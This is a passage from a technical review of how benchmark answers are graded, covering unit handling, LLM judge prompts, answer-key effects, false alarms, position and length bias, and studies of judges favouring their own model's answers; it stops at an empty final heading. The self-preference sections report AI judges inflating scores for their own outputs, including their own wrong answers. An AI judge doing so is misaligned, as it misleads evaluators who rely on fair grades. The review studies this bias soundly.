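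Reading the units that models wrote was harder. Before the main tests, Nusrat traced every failure of the three strongest models in a pilot. Four were faults in the benchmark, including three in how the grader read answer formats. Earlier versions of the grader had misgraded "2.956 mm Al", where "Al" names the material (aluminium), and "cGy/MU at d_max", where "at d_max" gives the measurement depth. The final grader strips such labels and also handles "Gy/100 MU", where 100 is part of the unit.

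Published breakdowns of grading errors rarely report unit-related errors separately. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) names unit conversion as one of the main weaknesses of existing graders and gives the example of 600 nm and 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m, which are equal, but it doesn't report how often such errors occur. Feng and colleagues took about 63,000 cases on which their labelling models had disagreed and sorted them into 15 types of error, none specific to units.

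Zhang comes closest to measuring the false-rejection rate, though in a related task. The test set has 1,500 pairs of a statement from a scientific source and a summary of it, and the checker must decide whether the summary reports the quantities correctly. A small language model trained for the task recognised 96.7% of correct summaries. When Zhang rewrote quantities in equivalent forms, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C, it recognised only 36.5% and wrongly rejected the other 63.5%. Adding converted quantities to the training data raised recognition to 98.2%, so the model could learn conversions but had lacked examples of them.

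Zhang also measured how well different systems detected summaries whose unit had the wrong dimensions. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect system.

| System | F1 for unit errors |
|---|---|
| Quantity extractor with pint | 0.548 |
| Zhang's rule-based checker | 0.620 |
| Small model trained for the task | 0.923 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.975 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.000 |

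The rule-based systems use the same library as MedPhysBench's grader, so unit conversion is unlikely to be their main weakness. They have to find each quantity in running text and match it with the right one in the source, whereas a homework system gets a single quantity from an input box. The large models did much better without training for the task. Their lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because language models also wrote the summaries and labelled the errors. However, in a human check of 50 items, 94% of the labels matched the human judgment.

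## Asking a language model whether the answer is correct

A rule-based checker cannot match "differential gravitational pull from the companion" with "tidal forces". An LLM judge can, because it reads both as ordinary text. It can also handle notation that no programmer foresaw, which is the main argument of *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents cases where symbolic comparison fails in Lighteval and SimpleRL, two popular frameworks, and reports clear improvements from using a language model instead. These cases show that a judge can accept correct answers that symbolic comparison rejects, but they don't measure how many wrong answers it accepts, which depends heavily on the grading task.

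| Job | What the judge sees | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | A response and the reference answer | Same or different |
| Checking without a key | A question and a response | Right or wrong |
| Marking | A response, usually with a solution or marking scheme | A number of marks |
| Choosing | Two responses to the same question | The better one |

### A matching prompt in detail

*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a physics benchmark built from textbook exercises and olympiad problems. When its rule-based checker rejects an answer, the answer goes to an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The judge receives the problem, the official solution, the reference answer, the student's full solution and the answer extracted from it. It decides only whether the extracted answer is equivalent to the reference answer. The prompt instructs it to accept a correct answer even if the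 reasoning was imperfect, and to reject a wrong number at the end of a correct derivation.

Most of the prompt lists differences the judge should ignore. Units may differ if the quantities are equal, and formulas may differ if they simplify to the same expression. A symbol such as c can replace its value. For a short verbal answer, the judge should accept any wording that names the same concept but reject an answer that names a related but different concept, so "radiation pressure" does not match "tidal forces".

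In the falling-ball example, where the accepted answers are √(2gh) and 4.85 m/s, these instructions make it clearer how to grade some of the eight responses than others.

| Response | Relevant instruction | Implied verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (2gh)^(1/2) | Accept algebraically equal formulas | Accept |
| 4.85 m/s | None needed | Accept |
| 17.5 km/h | Accept equivalent units and reasonable rounding | Accept |
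| 485 cm/s | Accept equivalent units | Accept |
| 4.90 m/s | Allow about 2%, but only for estimates | Reject, unless the judge counts it as rounding |
| 4.85 | None | Unclear |
| 4.85 m/s² | Answers must be physically equivalent | Reject |
| "about 5 m/s" | Answers must agree at the reference's precision | Reject |

The prompt also allows "equivalent sign conventions", so the judge must decide whether a minus sign reflects a convention or a mistake. A judge may decide unclear cases differently from one response to the next, whereas a rule-based checker would apply its tolerance and unit rules the same way every time.

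The judge must reply in a fixed format, with TRUE or FALSE alone on a line and a short justification below it. The grading code needs only the first line. The model writes the justification after the verdict, so the justification cannot affect the verdict, but it can help someone who audits the grades later. Chen and colleagues compare the judge's verdicts with those of their rules, not with human verdicts, so the comparison does not give the judge's error rates.

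A prompt can also include worked examples. The judge prompt in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) allows only trivial simplifications and illustrates the rule with sample cases. These accept 1.5 for 3/2 and (x + 1)² for x² + 2x + 1, but reject y² + 2y + 1 because the variable has changed. Examples make the intended strictness clearer than a phrase like "reasonable rounding". But a general prompt cannot specify the form every question requires, so question writers should be able to add their own instructions.

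### How much the answer key helps

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM and human marking on several kinds of physics work. The LLM markers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to the structured questions. The question setters had marked the 771 university exam answers, and three markers from Durham University had marked the 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. The essays and plots came from both students and AI models.

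In the table, the average error is the average gap between the LLM and human marks, as a share of the marks available. The rank correlation is 1 if the LLM and human marks put the work in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The figures are for the five models' average mark, except those for plots, which give the range across the three models that accept images.

| Work | What the judges had to go on | Average error | Rank correlation |
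|---|---|---|---|
| University exams | No solution | 21.6% | 0.696 |
| School and textbook questions | No solution | 12.7% | 0.849 |
| School and textbook questions | Correct solution | 8.3% | 0.885 |
| School and textbook questions | False solution | 31.6% | 0.772 |
| Essays | No marking guidance | 13.4% | 0.088 |
| Essays | Marking guidance | 12.9% | −0.044 |
| Essays | Guidance and marked examples | 3.2% | 0.034 |
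| Plots | A general 0–5 scale | 6.0–10.1% | 0.838–0.909 |

Giving the model a correct solution reduced its error on school and textbook questions by about a third. Individual human markers still did better, with an average error of 5.1%. This figure slightly understates their error, because each marker's own vote counted towards the majority mark used as the reference.

Yeadon and colleagues also looked at cases where all five models agreed but contradicted the human mark. Without a solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that deserved none. Providing a solution reduced this number to 2, but the number of fully correct answers that got zero from every model rose from 9 to 12. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a solution helps the judge spot wrong numbers, but can also lead it to reject valid alternatives because it compares answers too narrowly with that solution.

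In one of these unanimous rejections, the reference answer was 9.4 yards and the response was 9.361 yards. A numerical checker with a 1% tolerance would have passed it. One of the two remaining false acceptances is harder to prevent with a tolerance, because the response used the wrong physics to find the force on a cork but came within about 2% of the right number.

### When the key is wrong

To test whether judges rely on the solution they are given even when it is wrong, Yeadon and colleagues had a model corrupt correct solutions, for example by flipping a sign or doubling the main number. On the 652 questions where humans gave full marks, judges given a corrupted solution withheld about 29% to 60% of the marks, depending on the model. With the correct solution or none, they withheld about 4% to 12%.

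The judges follow the key partly because their instructions were to compare the answer with the supplied solution and to be strict. In a benchmark, a reference-based judge will therefore mostly reproduce the errors in a faulty key instead of revealing them. Looking for such errors is a separate task, which the judge should do without seeing the key.

### Checking an answer without a key

Without a key, the judge has to work out for itself whether the answer is right. Nusrat tested this in MedPhysBench, alongside the calculation questions described earlier. In the "worksheet check", the model sees a colleague's calculation step by step. In the "result check", it sees the same inputs but only the final result. Half of the calculations are correct and half contain one planted error. Ten models judged 150 of each kind in both formats, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra judged 75 of each kind.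 A false alarm, or false rejection, is a correct calculation that the model judged wrong.

| Model | Worksheet: errors caught | Worksheet: false alarms | Result: errors caught | Result: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 0% | 97% | 1% |
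| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 5% | 97% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 42% | 92% | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 61% | 95% | 71% |

The first five models caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors in both formats, with at most 4% false alarms, so the best current models can check this kind of calculation well without an answer key. But most of the errors were large, with 85% changing the result by at least 5% and 55% changing it by more than 20%. A simple program that flagged any result outside the usual range, without doing the calculation, caught 37% of the errors with 5% false alarms.

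When errors are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If GPT-6 Luna checks 10,000 results and 1% are wrong, it catches 95 of the 100 errors but also flags 12% of the 9,900 correct results, which is 1,188 false alarms. Only about 7% of its alarms are real. For the seven weaker models in the table, Nusrat calculates that at most 9% of alarms would be real. The estimates for the five strongest models range from 20% to 100%, but they are uncertain because each is based on at most 150 correct calculations. The same arithmetic applies to using a judge to find mistakes in a mostly correct answer key.

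False alarms could also introduce errors. In the result checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b raised 71 false alarms in total, and every one included a wrong "corrected" value.

### Questions the judge cannot solve

A language model judge without an answer key tends to misgrade questions that it would itself answer incorrectly. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such a judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A benchmark graded this way would understate a strong model's ability on the problems that distinguish it from weaker ones.

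Nusrat's follow-up test shows how this can happen. It used 20 versions of a calculation that sets how much radiation a treatment machine delivers. The planted error was a missing correction for distance, which made the setting 3.0% to 6.5% too high. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. As a judge, it then accepted all 20 wrong results and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones.

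A model that can solve a problem may still accept a wrong answer to it. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that omitted it. Claude Opus 5.5 did all 20 calculations correctly and caught the omission in every worksheet, but it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results when they were shown without working. Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, so the counts illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

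Older results also show that solving and judging are different skills. *U-MATH* (Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 1,084 solutions to university mathematics problems, this time with a reference answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36.1% of the benchmark's text problems and Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 59.0%, but they were almost equally good judges. The best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rejected 22.5% of correct solutions and accepted 15.5% of wrong ones, a Youden's J of 0.62. Those models are long out of date, but it is still better to choose a judge by testing how well it judges than by its score as a solver.

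### Marking derivations, essays and plots

To mark a derivation, a judge must follow each step and decide how many marks to deduct for an error. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues had experts grade 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. Each problem had its own marking scheme, which a language model drafted and experts verified. They found that without a clear scheme, partial credit is highly subjective and varies from one solution to another.

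Judges can be too lenient with proofs. *QEDBench* compares seven judges with human experts on more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level results. Many of the judges gave high scores to polished proofs with serious logical mistakes, and one, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of solutions.

LLM judges can also be too strict with valid work. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) describes judges that mark standard solutions accurately but reject sound steps written in an unfamiliar form. Rewriting solutions made the judges somewhat worse at assessing the final answer and much worse at finding the first wrong step. Both kinds of error would be expected if the judges rely partly on how a solution looks.

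This may be why student work is harder for judges to grade. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which uses problems from real high-school exams, judges had a failure rate of 28.7% on students' solutions and 12.8% on solutions that language models had written for the same problems. Yeadon and colleagues used AI-written answers for their structured questions, so they treat those results as an upper limit on performance with real students. A school that wants to use a judge should test it on its own students' work.

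In the essay part of Yeadon and colleagues' study, five people marked 55 scripts, each containing five short essays. Giving the LLM judges marked examples cut their average error from about 13 marks out of 100 to 3.2, which is less than the 6.8 marks by which the human markers differed from each other. But the judges' ranking of the scripts remained unrelated to the human ranking. The error fell because the judges used the examples to cluster their marks around the human average, so the lower error does not show that they could tell better scripts from worse ones.

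The human markers did not agree on the ranking either, with an average correlation of only 0.054 between pairs. The study cannot show whether the judges were bad at ranking essays, because it has no reliable ranking to compare them with. The judges did much better on plots, probably because a good plot has features that are easy to identify, such as labelled axes and sensible scales. They also saw the notebook that led up to each plot, while the human markers did not.

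### Choosing between two responses

Pairwise judging is less useful for technical answers, since the better of two responses may still be wrong. It also introduces position bias, which Zheng and colleagues measured in 2023 by showing judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs, and for another 30% it favoured whichever answer came first.

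Judges can also favor longer answers. In another of their tests, they padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list each answer already contained. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred it in 91%. All three models are obsolete, so these figures show that the biases exist but not how large they are in current judges.

Position bias persists. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that severe position bias can coexist with test-retest reliability above 0.95, which means that a judge gives almost the same verdicts when it repeats the task. A judge that always picked the first response, for example, would be perfectly consistent. Repeating a comparison therefore reduces random variation but cannot remove a bias that affects every run. Swapping the order of the responses can expose position bias, and a cautious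 grader will record a preference only if the judge picks the same response in both orders.

The audit also shows why raw agreement with human choices is misleading. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ corrects agreement for chance. If a judge and a person agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation questions, raw agreement exceeded κ by 33.8 to 41.2 points for all 21 judges. According to a summary of *Reliability without Validity*, which covers about 541,000 judgments, some judges moved as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks.

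A further possible bias, a preference for the judge's own model's answers, is harder to measure because those answers may really be better.

### Showing the working and reasoning before the verdict

MedPhysBench gives a reason to show the judge the working when there is no answer key. When the models saw only the result, six of the seven weaker ones raised more false alarms, and the increase was statistically significant for four of them. The false-alarm rate for gpt-oss-20b rose from 5.3% to 38.7%. But the working can also mislead a judge, as it did when GPT-6 Luna accepted the faulty worksheets.

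A matching judge needs the working less, because it has the answer key. Seeing the end of the response can help if the extraction code has cut off a unit or picked up the wrong number, but the rest is more text that could sway the judge. Chen and colleagues show the judge the whole response and tell it to ignore the derivation. Showing only the question, the key and the final statement seems a safer default, although none of these studies compares the two approaches directly.

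According to *Rethinking LLM Judges*, which uses two sets of human-graded competition mathematics, judges often agreed more closely with human graders when they reasoned in a deliberate structure before giving a verdict. Unrestricted reasoning often made judges less consistent and did not significantly change their performance.

Chernyshev and colleagues found something similar with older models. When they replaced a general instruction to think step by step with a list of specific steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 69.1 to 80.7 on a scale that combines performance on right and wrong solutions. But Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 68.2 to 61.0, largely because it failed to reach a verdict more often. A prompt that improves one judge may harm another, so anyone who changes the model should test the prompt again.

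### General and specially trained judges

Some developers train a smaller model specifically to judge answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that such judges can outperform much larger general models and are less prone to common biases. They ask whether these judges remain reliable as the models being judged improve and the questions change.

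Two benchmarks, both called VerifyBench, compare language-model judges. *VerifyBench* (2025), by Li and colleagues, covers several subjects and found that specially trained judges were more accurate overall but struggled when answers were expressed in different ways. General models recognised more of the correct answers, especially when they were large, saw the full response and could reply freely, but their criteria were less precise. The other *VerifyBench* (2025), by Yan and colleagues, found that judges, especially smaller ones, had considerable difficulty even with a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that on the harder questions in this second benchmark, general models lost about 20 points of accuracy and the best systems lost about 8.

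For a fixed benchmark with familiar answer formats, a trained judge is therefore a reasonable choice. A large general model is safer when the answers vary widely or come from models developed after the judge was trained. Gupta and Joshi report that as the model writing the answers got stronger, a judge without an answer key went from correctly rejecting 68% of wrong answers to rejecting only 17%. Stronger models presumably make mistakes that are harder to spot.

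### Responses and verdicts that do not fit

A judge needs an option for responses it cannot fairly call right or wrong. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a specially trained judge with a separate "invalid" category for abnormal responses, such as those that stop partway or repeat themselves. Some judges accept responses with no content, so ordinary code should confirm that a response contains an answer before the judge sees it.

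A judge can also fail to return a readable verdict, as Mistral Large 3 did on 23 of its 300 result checks in MedPhysBench. Its Youden's J was 0.05 with those checks included and 0.09 without them, so it was a poor judge either way. Evaluators should report missing verdicts separately, as they should with timeouts from a symbolic checker.

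## Whether a judge favours its own model's answers

Developers often use the same few leading models to answer benchmark questions and to grade the answers, so a judge may grade its own model's answers. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score those answers higher than equally good answers from other sources. Because this leniency benefits only one model, it can change the ranking.

Bias towards a judge's own answers is hard to measure because those answers may be better than the alternatives. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions. On 60 of them both are right or both are wrong, on 30 only A is right, and on 10 only B is right. A perfect judge would pick A's answer in 30 of the 40 cases where only one model is right, or 75%. If A is the judge and picks its own answer in 75% of those cases, it may be judging well rather than showing bias.

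### The first explanations

Early studies mostly used tasks such as conversation and summarising, where it is hard to be certain which response is better. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed familiarity as the cause instead. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own output usually has low perplexity. A judge that favours low-perplexity text will therefore favour its own answers even if it does not recognise them. Chae, Kim and colleagues summarise both explanations in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) and describe the cause as contested.

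### Deserved and harmful self-preference

Questions with checkable answers remove the uncertainty about the quality of the responses. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on such questions, taken from MATH-500, MMLU and MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. Each judge compared its own responses with those of seven other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

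Questions where exactly one of the two responses was right were the most informative. When Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself on such questions in MATH-500, its response was right 96.6% of the time, so most of its self-preference was deserved. But when the other response was right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time.

Both figures can be high because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's own response is right on 95 of 100 such questions, and the judge votes for its own response on 93 of those 95 and on 4 of the other 5. Its response is then right in 93 of the 97 cases where it votes for itself (96%), but it also votes for itself in 4 of the 5 cases where its response is wrong (80%).

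Models that solved more problems also tended to favour their own wrong answers more often, which Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. But the questions a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard, so it may misjudge other models' answers to them just as often.

### Subtracting a neutral verdict

Where there is no answer key, a panel of other models can stand in for one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was under test, to compare the same pairs of responses as the judge. They call the panel's majority vote the gold judgment and define

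DBG score = judge's win rate for its own model − gold win rate for the same model

On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers. It gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while the gold judgment gave it 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Llama gave Qwen 50.0% on the same responses, so comparing only the two models' judgments would suggest that Qwen favours itself.

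Small DBG scores should be interpreted cautiously because the gold judgment is uncertain. The panel and the people chose the same response in 74 of the 100 pairs that both judged.

The largest DBG scores may not show self-preference, because a weak model that picks winners at random can also score highly. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14B version scored only 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that small models favour themselves more. But a model that picks at random gives itself a win rate of 50%, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 points.

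### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control that separates poor judgment from self-preference. They begin by splitting the bias into two parts, using three quantities:

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own response really is better.
- LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own response when that response is better.
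- ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the same probability when its own response is worse.

The bias is the judge's overall rate of voting for itself minus the rate it deserves, Acc. This works out as

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is credit that the judge's responses received without earning it, and the second is credit that they earned but did not receive. If Acc is 0.6, ILSP is 0.40 and LSP is 0.85, then

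Bias = 0.4 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07

This judge chooses its own response 67% of the time, but that response is better only 60% of the time. The two terms can cancel, so a small overall bias can hide a problem. If LSP fell to 0.73, the bias would be almost zero, but the judge would still choose its own response in 40% of the cases where it was worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP.

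An ILSP of 40% does not prove self-preference either, since a judge that guessed would score 50%. The control measures how often the judge makes the same mistake when the wrong answer is not its own. In the falling-ball question, suppose the judge's own model forgets the factor of two in √(2gh) and answers 3.43 m/s, another model correctly answers 4.85 m/s, and the judge votes for 3.43 m/s with a probability of 40%.

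If the 3.43 is replaced with a third model's wrong answer, such as 23.5 m/s from forgetting the square root, and the judge votes for that answer with a probability of 37%, only 3 of the 40 points are specific to its own answer. The other 37 reflect its difficulty in judging the question. Roytburg and colleagues repeat this comparison for every question the judge got wrong, averaging over all the suitable wrong answers from other models, and test whether the mean difference is above zero.

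They applied the control to four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen groups. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. They attribute the removed portion to the judges' uncertainty. Of the 54 results in their main table, 28 remained statistically significant and 21 were zero or negative. In the abstract, they link the 89.6% to the results that stayed significant, but the table supports the explanation in the main text. The average reduction in the table is 89.6% without the four results on news summaries and about 93% with them.

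The control also confirms the suspicion about Qwen2.5-0.5B. On AlpacaEval, its probability of choosing its own worse answers was 49.8%, almost exactly the same as for other models' worse answers. On the news summaries from the 2024 work on self-recognition, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own worse summaries than other models' worse ones.

Some judges still favoured their own model's answers. In the table below, the figure before each arrow is the original ILSP, and the figure after it is the remainder after subtracting the control. Bold marks statistically significant remainders.

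| Judge | MATH-500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 → **20.0** | 62.0 → **19.3** | 25.8 → **10.3** |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1 → **12.4** | 67.6 → **17.1** | 15.3 → 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7 → −2.8 | 60.0 → **12.9** | 25.8 → **6.9** |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 → −3.8 | 65.4 → **23.3** | 38.7 → **9.0** |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28.3 → −2.1 | 46.8 → **7.3** | 37.8 → **6.5** |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7 → 1.4 | 43.2 → 0.9 | 41.0 → **8.4** |
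| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6 → −5.1 | 18.7 → −12.6 | 28.0 → −0.3 |

Qwen2.5-72B is the only one of the 11 judges with significant remaining self-preference on all three benchmarks, although its MATH-500 figure is based on just 20 wrong answers. Larger models tend to keep more of their self-preference than smaller ones. On open-ended tasks, Gemma-2-9B kept the most, at 22.9 points on AlpacaEval. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also kept significant self-preference on AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness.

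Part of the remaining advantage could come from the judge agreeing with the answer. A judge that would calculate 3.43 m/s may favour any response that gives 3.43 m/s, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only other models' responses that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three benchmarks in the table, the judge's own response still had an advantage of about 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. These judges therefore also seem to favour something in the wording or reasoning of their own responses.

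### Current models and the effect of labels

Most of those judges date from 2024. Two studies from August and September 2026 tested newer models and reached results that seem to conflict.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. The measure of bias is the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer minus the rank its own model gave it. Because every judge ranks the same answer, writing better answers does not raise a model's bias score.

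All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97 places, but it could not have had a much larger one, because the other judges ranked its answers second on average.

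In the same study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Raw scores can mislead about self-preference because, unlike ranks, they depend on how strict a judge is in general.

Chae and colleagues prevented writing style from influencing the scores by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 sentences. The same models then scored all 300 selections on four seven-point scales, again without knowing which model had made each one.

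Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but most other judges also gave Kimi's selections high scores. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly every selection the same scores. Leaving out judges after seeing their scores can bias a result, but self-preference was also not significant in a second analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them.

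The most likely way to reconcile the two studies is that the preference comes from the text being judged. An answer to a medical question reflects the model's style, layout and idea of what a good answer contains, and a judge from the same model tends to share that idea. A selection of 20 sentences reflects much less of this, although a simple classifier could still identify which model had made the selection half the time, against 10% by chance. The medical study cannot establish whether the rankings that models gave their own answers were more accurate than those from other judges, because it had no answer key and the doctors' review was incomplete.

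Chae and colleagues then tested the effect of stating who had made a selection. They paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally, and showed each selection with both labels.

| Average score out of 7 | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

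Labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's changed its score by about 0.4 points, whereas its true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six raised the scores of answers labelled as their own and lowered those of answers labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised only the former, and GPT-5.5 lowered only the latter.

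This was a creative task with no right answers. In a follow-up with 90 research proposals, the effect on the overall score was smaller, at 0.2 points out of 10, and the "own" label lowered the feasibility score. Chae and colleagues did not test questions with checkable answers.

In the medical study, by contrast, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues put each model's name on its answer. A name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" may have less effect than the words "your own" because the judge's prompt does not necessarily include the judge's own name.

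### From choosing between answers to matching a key

Most of these studies asked judges to choose between responses or rank them, without an answer key. A judge that matches responses to a key may have less room to favour its own model's answers.

The closest evidence comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), in which 12 judges applied yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check. Some criteria came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "use no commas". Others came from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, for which judges had to predict whether a piece of code would pass a particular test.

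Each judge's self-preference was measured as its false-acceptance rate on its own model's failures divided by its average rate on failures from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | Benchmark | Own failures accepted | Others' failures accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | IFEval | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | IFEval | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | IFEval | 35.9% | 36.6% | 0.98 |
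| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | LiveCodeBench | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | LiveCodeBench | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 comes from 7 accepted failures out of 32. Qwen3-235B accepted most failures from all models, so its self-preference is a smaller problem than its general leniency.

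The ratio of 20 for GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench is more striking, but it changes the score only modestly. GPT-5 failed 337 tests and, as a judge, accepted 128 of them. At the rate it accepted other models' failures, it would have accepted about 6. The extra 122 would raise its measured pass rate by about 2 percentage points, because it failed so few of the roughly 5,800 tests. The same error rates would add about 7 points to the score of a model that failed a fifth of the tests.

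Strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, which could explain some of the gap. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell but was still between 5 and 12. GPT-5 may have misread a problem when writing the code and then misread it in the same way when judging, much as Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated its own error as a judge in Nusrat's test. Repeating a mistake in this way would inflate the score even without favouritism.

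They also tested the two explanations from 2024, self-recognition and familiarity, using the nine judges with open weights. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its other outputs, which fits the link with self-recognition. The evidence for familiarity was weaker, because the ratio was still 1.48 when they compared only the outputs that were least surprising to each judge.

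Self-preference can affect scores more when the criteria are subjective. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100 relative to its usual strictness, and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Both figures are measured against a majority vote of five judges, since no program can check whether a reply communicates well.

These results suggest that self-preference shrinks as the criterion leaves less to the judge's opinion. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was significantly more severe when judges chose between two responses than when they checked each criterion separately. Whether code will pass a test has an objective answer, but the judge has to work it out, so LiveCodeBench resembles grading without a key. IFEval is closer to grading with a key, because the judge can compare the text directly with a stated requirement.

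A judge can still favour its own model's answers when it is given a reference answer. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that accept images as well as text, with and without references. References significantly changed self-preference in most cases, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models still had a relatively strong bias when given references.

None of these studies measures self-preference when a judge matches a short technical answer with a key. The effect is probably small for an answer such as 485 cm/s, where the judge has little discretion. It could be larger for "about 5 m/s", a sign that might reflect a different convention, or a sentence describing a mechanism. The percentages from pairwise studies are not a sound basis for correcting scores from reference-based judging.

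### Reducing the effect

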